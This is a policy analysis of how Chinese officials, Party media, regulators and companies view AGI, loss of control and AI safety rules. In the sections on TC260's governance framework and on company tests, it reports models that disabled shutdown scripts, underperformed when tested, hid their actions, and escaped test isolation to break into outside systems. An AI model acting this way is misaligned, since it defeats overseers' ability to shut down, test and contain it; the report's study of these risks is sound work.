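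On 16 October two ministries published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls could restrict models with 2 trillion or more parameters, as well as smaller ones with certain world-leading capabilities. K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above the 2-trillion threshold, according to Chan's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026). The draft does not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model online, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

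It also leaves plenty of room for open models. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account affiliated with state television said that open-source releases would get licences automatically and that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered theirs. Moonshot posted the weights of K3.1 Pro, which is as large as K3, less than three weeks after the draft came out.

DeepSeek has since set its own limits on releasing model weights. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that, under a policy the company published on 3 December, releasing a model's weights now needs a separate approval from offering the model online. Before deciding, DeepSeek will compare each new model with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones. A DeepSeek model that overtook its American rivals would therefore face much more scrutiny than one that trailed them, and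 might stay closed.

These moves are mild evidence that officials have begun to see the best models as strategic assets. They are weaker evidence that officials believe in AGI, because the same draft restricts 12 solar-power technologies. Beijing may simply be protecting another industry where it expects to be strong.

### What the adoption figures count

Chen and Gu report that more than 30% of China's larger manufacturers have adopted AI and that over 600 million people use generative AI. Those users are about 43% of the population, which is below the AI+ target of 70% by 2027, if the two percentages measure similar things.

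The article gives no source for either number and doesn't define adoption. Chinese statistics define "larger" manufacturers as those with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million), so the figure leaves out small workshops, where adoption is probably lower. A factory might count as an adopter whether it uses AI to plan its entire production or only to check for scratches with one camera. A government office might also count if it installs a chatbot to meet a target and then ignores it.

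None of these figures measures productivity. Chen and Gu's best example is the appliance maker Midea, where AI inspection now keeps pace with the production line, but they don't say how much money or labour this saved. Caixin Global cites productivity gains of 14–50% from Stanford's AI Index, but those gains weren't measured in Chinese factories. To measure the effect in China, researchers would need to compare the change in output per worker at factories that adopted AI with the change at similar factories that didn't over the same period.

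### Robots, research and talent

China leads the US in robots, according to figures from Stanford's index reported in Caixin Global. But most industrial robots repeat programmed movements, so this lead is better evidence of strength in manufacturing than in AI. In the same index, robots succeeded at only 12% of real-world tasks. The first country to make robots reliable at such tasks could gain far more than the country with the most robots today.

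China also leads in publications, with 41% of the top AI papers. Chen and Gu add that six of the ten biggest applicants for generative AI patents are headquartered in China. The US leads on notable models, 50 to 30. Patent counts mostly reflect the volume of filings. Papers are the best of these measures for basic research, but they increasingly miss frontier work because companies have good reason not to publish valuable discoveries.

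Talent is harder to compare because many researchers who trained in China work in American laboratories, so China leads if researchers are counted by where they trained, but the US leads if they are counted by where they work. The number of teams able to build a strong model is an indirect sign of talent. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, compares dozens of strong Chinese developers with three American leaders. Having many developers makes China less dependent on any one company, but it also spreads scarce chips among them, which makes it harder for any of them to build the world's best model.

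### Which version of the goal is within reach

China has a good chance of leading in the use of AI by 2030, at least by its own figures, and it already leads in open models, robots and papers. If the goal means having the most capable model, China will probably miss it because it lacks good chips. It could still succeed if efficient methods come to matter more than computing power, or if American laboratories slow down and Chinese ones don't. China has already met the goal under the more modest translation of the 2017 plan, which calls for it to become "a major centre" of AI innovation.

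## Statements by leaders and the Party press on AGI and human survival

In their main statements on AI since 2025, China's top political leaders have neither predicted AGI nor warned that AI could wipe out humanity. The plainest official Chinese warning about human survival comes from a lower-ranking source, a November 2026 article in the Party journal *Qiushi*. How much it reveals about the leadership's views depends mainly on whether anyone more senior repeats it.

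### Ding and Xi in 2025

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang gave an early version of the leadership's position at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. He said that a driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work, and he spoke against unrestrained international competition in AI. The remark is a sign of concern about safety, but Ding was presenting safety as a way to develop AI faster. China also had far fewer advanced chips than the US, and a country that is behind has reasons to dislike an all-out race whatever its leaders think of AGI.

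At a Politburo study session on AI on 25 April 2025, Xi called both the opportunities and the risks "unprecedented", according to the official readout. He told officials to focus on applications, and asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. It is unclear from the readout which risks he meant, and the word could apply to mass unemployment as easily as to human extinction.

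### Xi's Shanghai speech of July 2026

Xi made his fullest public statement on AI on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He had never before attended the event in person, though it began in 2018, according to Ma (2026) in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*.

In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), which Xinhua published, Xi compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. He called it a new engine of economic growth and said it was moving from the digital world into the physical one. He did not mention AGI. He came closest when he asked how people should get along with "thinking machines", but he did not answer the question.

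On safety, Xi said that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity" and remain "always under human control". He asked governments to take seriously both the "inherent" and the "secondary" risks of AI. The "inherent" risks are presumably those that come from the technology itself, so Xi was not concerned only with human misuse.

His list of safeguards was almost the same as in April 2025, though that readout did not include the phrase about human control. China had already asked developers to keep AI under human control in its Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. Analysts who treat the phrase as a response to the advances of 2026 are therefore reading too much into it.

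Xi also used the phrase "secure and controllable", which is even vaguer. Chinese officials have long applied it to computer equipment that foreign suppliers can't tamper with or cut off. An official who calls for "controllable" AI may be worried that AI could escape human control, that a chatbot could discuss banned historical topics, or that Nvidia could stop selling chips.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks Xi sees AI as a technology that will help a huge number of industries. He told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Americans interpret every advance and every accident as a clue to whether AGI is close, while China's political leaders look at new evidence without a conclusion about AGI in mind. This account fits Xi's two main statements, and it implies that Chinese leaders could change their minds if the evidence changed. Sheehan was speaking two months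 before the *Qiushi* article.

### A commentary one week later

On 24 July *Qiushi*'s website published its commentary on the break-in by OpenAI's models. The author, Zhong, discussed the subject in much more depth than Xi had. Zhong explains the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which a powerful AI whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up the Earth's land and energy. Zhong concludes that an AI can be dangerous without malice, and that it can combine thousands of small, harmless steps into something its designers never imagined.

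Zhong then quotes foreigners on the risk. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had put the chance of a complete loss of control at 10–20%, and Elon Musk had warned that AGI could threaten human existence. But Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong agrees that loss of control is a real risk, but mentions the threat to human existence only as Musk's opinion.

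The commentary also has a political purpose. Zhong blames the break-in on America's market-led policy, says European regulation holds back innovation, and presents Xi's four proposals from the Shanghai speech as the answer. Loss of control was easy to write about in this case because the AI belonged to an American company.

### Chen Yixin's essay and the reply to calls for a slowdown

Chinese newspapers also reported American fears of extinction. On 10 September 2026 Guangming Online, a state news site, carried a *Global Times* report that three Anthropic researchers had warned that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. An English translation is in Cowhig (2026), *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*.

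Three days later Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay about the dangers of AI. He named six main risks, including one to the security of the political regime, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, Semafor, 2026). The Straits Times column on China's fears reports that the greatest concern was that deepfakes, influence operations and large-scale "cognitive warfare" could damage social stability. The second was that cyberattacks would make it easier to steal personal and sensitive information. Chen did not mention human extinction.

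The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact* (2026) describes the danger Chen had in mind as an immediate threat to the Party's hold on power. The chatbots and image generators of 2026 are already capable enough to pose that threat.

At about the same time, the Chinese government rejected American calls to slow down and dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering". Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, adds that Beijing saw the calls as an attempt to hold China back. That view is a judgement about American motives, which officials had reason to distrust after four years of chip controls. An official could believe both that AI might kill everyone and that American companies were using the danger to protect their lead.

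The official reply was also harsher than much of the Chinese discussion. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found that people in Chinese technology and policy circles were sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject it outright, much like their American counterparts. In the same week as the reply, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks the Anthropic researchers described.

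### The warning in *Qiushi*

The warning about human survival appeared on 16 November 2026, in issue 22 of the printed journal. It is in Qing Yuan's article *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance", 2026). The article has 17 paragraphs, and the warning takes up one sentence. The author is more confident about some parts of that sentence than others:

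| Chinese wording | Meaning | How firmly Qing Yuan puts it |
|---|---|---|
| 前沿模型已有脱离人类约束的迹象 | The most advanced models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints | As a fact |
| 有可能发展出与人类预期不一致的目标 | AI may develop goals that differ from what humans expect | As a possibility during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) |
| 甚至可能出现威胁人类生存的重大安全风险 | Major safety risks that threaten human survival may even appear | As a further possibility |

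Qing Yuan calls all this "even more alarming" (更令人警惕的是) than the dangers listed earlier in the paragraph, which include fake recordings of politicians, automated attacks on cities' water and power systems, and autonomous weapons whose mistakes could escalate a conflict.

The reasoning resembles the usual Western argument for existential risk. Qing Yuan describes AI as a technology that can improve itself and says that advanced agents already show signs of continuous "self-evolution", so conventional tests can't predict these agents' limits. Such systems might acquire goals of their own, and people might not survive the result. The article gives no date or probability and doesn't explain how a mismatch in goals would lead to deaths. It also gives no example of a model escaping its constraints, although Qing Yuan probably had the OpenAI break-in in mind.

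The article does not contain the terms "AGI" or "superintelligence" in Chinese or English, so a researcher who searched the Party press for them would miss the press's strongest warning about AI.

The proposals are much milder than the warning. Qing Yuan wants countries to share tools for detecting risks and deepfakes, set safety red lines, and keep AI under human control, but also asks governments to leave industry room to experiment. Qing Yuan does not propose a pause or a slower pace, and says countries should begin with "low-sensitivity" subjects such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there.

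Qing Yuan probably considers the danger real but distant, since this would be a strange order of work for someone who thought extinction was a few years away. Qing Yuan explains the order by saying that rivalry between blocs makes full agreement impossible for now, blaming "certain countries" for export controls and exclusive clubs. The resulting distrust, in this account, makes it hard to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessment. Given that explanation, the author may instead think the danger is urgent and the politics hopeless.

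### "Explosion" or "burst"

The dispute over 智能爆发 is about the meaning of 爆发, the ordinary word for a volcanic eruption or an outbreak of disease. A writer who wanted to be unmistakable could have used 智能爆炸 ("intelligence explosion"), since 爆炸 is the word for a bomb going off.

If the phrase means "intelligence explosion", Qing Yuan is referring to I. J. Good's idea, but if it means "burst", Qing Yuan may only be describing the rapid progress of the past few years.

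The context favours "explosion", because the preceding paragraph is about AI that improves itself. But Qing Yuan seems to use "self-improvement" (自主迭代) loosely, and also uses it in the proposals to explain why rules need to be flexible.

Both translations include the threat to human survival, so the choice between them matters less than the argument over it suggests. In one respect the weaker translation makes the warning more urgent, because a burst of progress is already under way, while an explosion in Good's sense may be decades away or may never happen. Chinese verbs have no tense, and nothing else in the sentence shows whether Qing Yuan thinks the process has begun.

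### How much authority the article has

Zhong's July commentary appeared on *Qiushi*'s website and presented the warning as Elon Musk's opinion. Four months later, the printed journal published the warning as the author's own opinion. This change supports Sheehan's view that no outlet of this rank had used stronger language on existential risk.

The *People's Daily*, another important Party outlet, discussed the subject before *Qiushi* did, publishing a dialogue on superintelligence with the scientist Zeng Yi in January 2026. A month later China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) ran excerpts in English under the subtitle "Better slow than sorry". State newspapers were therefore willing to print an argument for caution, at least when a scientist made it and no American company was asking China to slow down.

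Nobody outside the journal seems to know who Qing Yuan (青原) is. The article gives no job title or institution, which would fit a pen name. If the name stands for the journal's editors, the article is an institutional commentary. If Qing Yuan is an individual scholar, the article carries less authority, and the warning may be one person's opinion that the editors found acceptable.

The sentence was deliberate. On 27 November *Qiushi*'s website published an excerpt, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?", 2026), which repeated the warning word for word but omitted the proposals. By then foreign analysts had noticed the warning, and Xi had met Trump. If a senior official had objected to the warning, the editors would probably have cut it.

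But the interest may come from only a few people. The website lists Sheng Wei and Zhou Luming as the editors of both Zhong's July commentary and the November excerpt. Two like-minded editors could produce a series of warnings without any change in the leadership's views.

The same publisher has also printed nearly the opposite view. *Hongqi Wengao*, the magazine in which Yang described AI as a tool of production, is *Qiushi*'s sister publication. In June, Yang called panic about machines replacing people a misunderstanding that could lead to strategic misjudgement, and denied that AI has independent consciousness or makes value judgements. In November, Qing Yuan warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations. The Party's theory magazines would be unlikely to disagree so openly if it had a settled line on the question.

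Zhong and Qing Yuan use the same passage of about 50 Chinese characters, which matches the part of Xi's speech about laws, monitoring, early warning, emergency response and human control. Because the passage comes from the top leader and Party writers copy it exactly, it appears to be an official formulation (*tifa*). Xi's speech contains no equivalent of the sentence about human survival.

The article is therefore not binding, but it's fairly good evidence that people close to the leadership consider existential risk a respectable subject. If top leaders thought the idea was nonsense, the editors of their main theory journal would have been taking a risk by printing and then reprinting the article. It's much weaker evidence that the leaders themselves share the fear, and almost no evidence of when they expect AGI.

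### The Trump–Xi talks

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They agreed at the first meeting to begin a government dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report by Tsinghua University's CISS.

Before his Washington meeting with Xi, Trump wrote that "Super Intelligence (SI)" would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", as The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026) reports. The administration uses that term for all AI, so the post isn't evidence that he and Xi discussed superintelligence in the technical sense.

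On 26 September, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson described "in-depth discussions on artificial intelligence" and said that China "respects the U.S. formulation", according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The spokesperson kept using the term "artificial intelligence", although some headlines made the remark sound like a concession, including CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

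The scholar Jiang Yuhao was blunter about the new name in a Chinese policy journal. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) summarises his argument that renaming AI does nothing about its failure to raise productivity outside the technology industry. According to the same report, the two governments agreed on 26 September to set up a formal AI dialogue, with a session due in November. This seems to be the dialogue they had already agreed to in May.

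The American account of the Shenzhen meeting was more detailed than the Chinese one. On 20 November Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails" for AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs notes that China's record is short and adds little. Catherine Thorbecke reports in her December column *The AI arms race has a new front* that, according to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks contained the military agreement.

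The missing text makes Bessent's claim hard to assess. Xi may have agreed in conversation to something his diplomats did not want to publish, or Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into a specific promise. A specific promise would have a precedent, since in November 2024 the White House reported that Xi and President Biden had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

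Even a signed agreement on military decisions would be little evidence of belief in AGI. Present-day AI can mistake a flock of birds for a missile, so even a general who thinks AGI is a fantasy has good reason to keep a person in charge of the response. Qing Yuan also treats the two dangers separately, warning first that faulty algorithms could escalate a war and then discussing AI that escapes control.

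The two governments differ most clearly in what they say superintelligence would do. Sheehan told Thompson that Bessent has said it will be "all over" if America loses AI to China, because superintelligence would let China destroy American cyber and nuclear capabilities. The Foreign Ministry's statement includes no such claim, but a diplomat would be unlikely to announce that belief even if the whole Politburo held it.

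### What each kind of statement is for

A statement is better evidence of what a speaker believes when it goes against the speaker's interests, and Xi, Chen and Qing Yuan had different interests. In Shanghai, Xi was speaking largely to developing countries. He offered them 5,000 places on training courses and a weather-warning system for 30 nations, and he presented the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new body based in the city. Predictions of AGI would not have suited the occasion, so their absence is only weak evidence of what he believes.

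A warning about human survival would have helped the case for a new governance body, because a frightened audience has more reason to join one. Xi's silence on extinction is therefore a little more informative than his silence on AGI. It suggests either that he doesn't take the danger very seriously or that he doesn't want to alarm people about a technology he is promoting.

As security minister, Chen has good reason to list every danger he can, because his ministry gains money and powers when the leadership feels threatened. The American warnings were widely reported that week, yet he left out the biggest one, about rogue AI. That is decent evidence that he did not find it convincing, or did not expect his readers to. He may instead have considered rogue AI another ministry's problem.

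Qing Yuan has an incentive to overstate the danger, because a more frightening risk strengthens the article's case for global governance. The survival sentence comes just before the conclusion that no single country can manage these risks alone. This is a reason to discount the warning somewhat. But *Qiushi* is written chiefly for Party officials, who are supposed to be spreading AI through the whole economy by 2030. Frightening them could slow that work, so an editor who thought the danger imaginary would have had little reason to print the warning.

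### What would signal a change of view

More articles like Qing Yuan's would add little unless they came from higher up or went further in what they asked for. The most useful signals are changes in a document's rank, in its wording, or in both:

| Change | What it would suggest | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Xi or a Politburo readout mentions a threat to human survival | Top leaders accept that AI could be an existential danger | Xi's speech and the 2025 readout both omit it |
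| The *People's Daily* and ministries copy Qing Yuan's sentence | The warning has become an official formulation | *Qiushi*'s own website has reprinted it |
| A central plan says "speed up" or "build" general AI | The government has begun to organise policy around AGI | The five-year plan outline says "explore" |
| A leader speaks in favour of slowing (放缓) or pausing (暂停) frontier work | Leaders fear AI enough to give up some growth | Beijing has rejected American calls to slow down |
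| China's own record of a US meeting names superintelligence or loss of control | Leaders consider it a matter for negotiation between states | The record of November mentions human control |

The first two would be evidence about danger, but neither would show that leaders expect AGI soon. A document would need to include a date or a large programme with a deadline to show that. The next good opportunities for such a document are the Central Economic Work Conference, which the leadership usually holds in December, and the Government Work Report of March 2027. The 2026 work report did not mention AGI, so even one clause on it would be a change.

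The November warning would look like the opinion of a few editors if *Qiushi* removed the sentence from its website, or if a more senior outlet repeated Yang's view that fear of machines is a misunderstanding.

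## Safety rules and institutions as evidence of official concern

Warning about AI takes an official little effort, whereas a rule that delays a product costs a company sales and takes up the time of the officials who enforce it. Binding rules are therefore usually better evidence of what a government worries about. By this standard, the Chinese government worries a great deal about what chatbots tell the public. Officials have also written about loss of control over AI in increasing detail since 2024, but no known Chinese rule requires a company to show that it can control a model before releasing it.

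### How a model reaches the public

The main rule is the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. A company needs approval if it offers the public in mainland China a service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. The process works roughly like this:

1. The company tests its training data and its model's answers, and writes a security assessment.
2. It sends the assessment to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, along with its blocked keywords and test questions.
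3. Provincial officials check the documents and question the model themselves.
4. The national administration reviews the case and adds approved services to a public register.

Officials call this "filing" (备案), but it works as a licence. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed it.

The tests come from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, which works under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance. In its security requirements of February 2024, the committee told companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample of 1,000, at least 90% of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of forbidden test questions. It could refuse no more than 5% of harmless ones on subjects such as China's political system and history, so a company couldn't pass by blocking every sensitive word. A national standard with similar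 tests followed in 2025.

The committee listed 31 risks to test for. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes the political ones, which include inciting subversion of the state, damaging the nation's image and promoting terrorism. The rest cover discrimination, business ethics, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. None of the 31 is about AI acting against its makers' wishes. Services must also suspend users who enter illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day.

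The Interim Measures also exempt companies that develop or use AI without offering it to the mainland public. This leaves a big gap in the rules' coverage of loss-of-control risks, because a model can do damage before its release. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers during a test, and a Chinese laboratory could have run the same test without asking the regulator for approval.

Registration is strong evidence that officials worry about content and social stability, but almost no evidence of what they think about AGI. It also shows that the government will delay products from an industry it wants to promote, so a general dislike of regulation can't explain why there is no similar rule on loss of control.

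### The 2024 sentence on deception and self-replication

TC260 also used one sentence of the same February 2024 requirements to tell companies to pay close attention to long-term risks and to be cautious with AI able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify", in Wasil and Durgin's translation.

The sentence has some force, because regulators used the document when reviewing applications. But the committee attached no test or threshold to it, so a company could comply by telling an official that it was being cautious. No regulator is known to have rejected a model on these grounds.

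The sentence is still useful evidence because the committee put it in a compliance manual for Chinese companies, where it would do little to impress foreigners. Someone involved in the drafting knew the Western debate about loss of control and thought Chinese developers should know it too. The sentence doesn't show how common that view was among officials. Wasil and Durgin can't show this either, because they deliberately looked for statements acknowledging extreme risks.

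### The governance framework, 2024 to 2026

TC260 has said much more about loss of control in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has updated every September. The Straits Times describes how the wording changed between the first two versions, and the 2026 version goes further.

| Version | What it contains on loss of control |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control |
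| 2.0 (2025) | A sudden "leap" in intelligence might come first; "preventing loss of control" becomes a principle |
| 3.0 (2026) | AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress; models have reportedly resisted shutdown and hidden their abilities |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) was partly a diplomatic document, written to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. The second version added a system for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern in the second version about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. An expert commentary on the regulator's website said that version's new principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

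The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes a "self-accelerating" trend (自加速态势) in which AI recursively improves itself. It adds that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of progress will outrun human foresight and control. This is close to the definition of the singularity, although the committee doesn't use the word. It published the framework two months before Qing Yuan's warning in *Qiushi* and used more technical language.

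The committee also describes incidents that it attributes to industry reports. Some models changed or disabled the shutdown script so that they could keep working after a user told them to shut down. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse or hid what they had done. Some escaped isolation and broke into real outside systems to improve their test scores. The committee classes this behaviour as an inherent risk of AI models and warns that it could make human intervention and safety tests less effective.

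In the framework, however, TC260 also calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and lists foreign export controls among the safety risks. It promises only to "study" common rules for catastrophic risks.

The framework is also not mandatory, though regulators may use it as a benchmark, according to the legal scholar Wen Yuheng in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). They would struggle to do so at present. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's technical centre, admitted that China still lacks routine professional testing of models' safety guardrails, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework focuses on"). In the same report, Li Yangchun of a state cyberspace institute describes a system of company self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks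 by regulators as if it already existed. Wang's account is more believable, because officials rarely gain by admitting a gap.

### Emergency plans and rules for agents

Other measures since 2025 follow the same pattern. TC260 has published guidelines for responding to AI emergencies, but *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter by the Chinese safety research firm Concordia AI, found only a brief reference in them to frontier risks (those from the most advanced models). The same issue reports that the revised Cybersecurity Law's new clause on AI creates no new legal requirements. The State Council's AI+ opinions call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, as Chen and Gu note, and the 15th Five-Year Plan outline has a chapter covering AI law and risk management. Both documents direct the government and place no duties on companies.

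The most specific measure is a set of guidelines on AI agents that the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies jointly issued in May 2026. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk. According to The Straits Times, developers must improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The phrase "operational loss of control" also covers everyday failures, such as an agent deleting the wrong files.

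After OpenClaw, an open-source agent, became popular, several agencies issued warnings and ran safety assessments aimed at cloud platforms, according to *AI Safety in China #26*, so officials do act on agents when a product is widely used. TC260 also set up a working group on AI safety and later proposed eight new standards for agents. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the committee's report on agents mostly covers data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and cascading failures, though it includes limits on autonomy and ways to intervene. The ban on AI companions for minors is a firmer measure than the report on agents.

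| Measure | Does it bind companies? | Who enforces it | Has anyone applied it to loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration (2023) | Yes | Cyberspace Administration | No, mainly to content |
| Sentence on deception and self-replication (2024) | Weakly | Cyberspace Administration, through registration | No known case |
| Governance framework (2024–2026) | No | Nobody, though regulators may refer to it | No known case |
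| Emergency-response guidelines (2025) | No | Nobody | No known case |
| Five-year plan outline (2026) | No, it binds the government | State Council and ministries | Laws still to come |
| Agent guidelines (2026) | In principle, but with no known penalties | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | No known case |

One reason for the lack of binding rules may be that officials think the danger is far off. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI could escape control, but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. This is some of the most direct evidence available on what official experts think about timing, but it predates the break-ins of summer 2026, and the think tank may have changed its view since.

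Another reason is that nobody has a reliable test for loss of control. That would justify the lack of a pass mark, but the government could still require companies to report incidents or limit what they do with very large models. The draft export controls of October 2026, which reflect worry about losing technology to foreigners, already use a threshold of 2 trillion parameters, so ministries can regulate models by size.

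Washington, like Beijing, has no binding test. An American executive order of June 2026 began a classified process for evaluating models' cyber abilities, but the process is voluntary, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. If weak rules proved that Chinese officials don't believe in the danger, they would prove the same about American officials.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

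China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 around the Paris AI summit. Its Chinese name includes the term "research network" and lists development before safety. The founders of the international network of safety institutes had left China out, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) presents the association as a way for China to take part in international discussions of AI safety.

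*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the institute as a coalition of existing bodies. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research groups under the industry ministry. Its leading figures include the former diplomat Fu Ying, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council.

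The association has no known power over companies. Some of its members test models, but the association itself did not, and it seemed to exist mainly to represent China abroad and advise the government. According to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, it had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website in its early days. A government that wanted to prevent an AI catastrophe at home would probably have done more than set up such an association.

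Singer and colleagues think that some of the experts are genuinely worried about catastrophe, but that the government backs them mainly because it wants a role in global discussions. The association's role in those discussions may be shrinking. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the new world AI organisation in Shanghai would replace the association as China's main vehicle abroad. In the principles of Framework 3.0, TC260 names the Shanghai organisation as a platform for cooperation and doesn't mention the association.

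### What Chinese companies do about safety

Since the law requires so little, companies' safety practices depend largely on what they volunteer to do. Seventeen Chinese companies had endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments by early 2025, according to Concordia AI (2025). In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, graded seven AI companies on safety and gave its only two Fs to Zhipu and DeepSeek. Such grades depend heavily on what companies publish, so a company can score badly for secrecy as well as for carelessness.

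DeepSeek may test new models for dangerous abilities without telling outsiders. A contributor to the online discussion *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* mentions an anonymous claim that it does, but puts the chance that DeepSeek runs state-of-the-art tests of this kind at less than one in five.

The most detailed Chinese plan for handling frontier risks came from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines", beyond which a model needs stronger safeguards, and "red lines" that a model should not cross, for dangers including cyberattacks, biological weapons, self-replication and deception. The laboratory then tested recent models and found that none crossed a red line, though some reasoning models crossed yellow lines on self-replication and deception. The framework is voluntary, and Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute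 that doesn't compete with DeepSeek or Moonshot at the frontier. The framework shows that Chinese specialists have relevant expertise, but it doesn't show whether companies apply it.

Tests of the companies' models are less reassuring. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that most of the coding models the state-affiliated think tank tested lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. In May 2026, Concordia AI found in its own monitoring that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, according to headlines in *AI Safety in China*. That month, Kimi K3 got around the limits of a British government test environment.

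China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, warns readers not to be mesmerised by Chinese safety promises or by well-connected groups such as Concordia AI that amplify them. The warning is fair, but it makes the poor results Concordia AI reported more credible, because they don't flatter the companies. China Media Project also asks why a country so fixated on regulating AI trails the US on basic safety. The most likely reason is that companies prepare for the tests they have to pass, which are about content. Observers in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* similarly found that laboratories treat safety as compliance, while regulators concentrate on content.

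State testers have been slow to widen their focus. The safety benchmark of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research group under the industry ministry, included topics such as "appeal for power", but its early 2025 update covered only hallucination (made-up answers), according to *ChinAI #343*. The academy has since added frontier risks. Some companies also seem to be doing more. Concordia AI's headlines from autumn 2026 mention a new safety department at ByteDance, a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and new limits on Kimi's use in cyberattacks. Companies may be responding to fear of hackers, to regulators or to their customers, so these measures are not good evidence that they expect AGI.

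### Whether the safety language is for foreigners

Sceptics think Beijing uses talk of AI safety to pursue other goals. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, writes that it wants an equal say in setting international AI standards. In Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), an analyst named Hart goes further, saying that Chinese officials used talks under the Biden administration mainly to gather information about the US and often sent diplomats with no technical expertise.

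Much of the evidence that optimists cite is diplomatic. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against superintelligence, includes China's signature on the 2023 Bletchley Declaration and its calls for a UN institution on AI. Even Framework 3.0 comes with a full English translation.

This explains the safety association well, but it is less convincing for the technical standards. Diplomats have little use for a section on how attackers can poison an agent's memory or a nine-page appendix on managing agents. Research institutes and companies helped draft the framework, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released"). Its users will mostly be Chinese developers. Its release ten days before Xi's visit to Washington is weak evidence of a diplomatic purpose, because the committee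 had released the earlier versions at the same annual event.

The simplest explanation for the warning about models that disable their own shutdown scripts is that the specialists who wrote it, and the regulators who approved it, think the problem is real. Safety could also be an excuse for political control, since the Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security" and the content rules plainly serve the Party. But officials already control what chatbots say through registration, and the warning gives them no further control. Senior officials have allowed the warning to be published but have not yet required companies to spend money preventing the problem.

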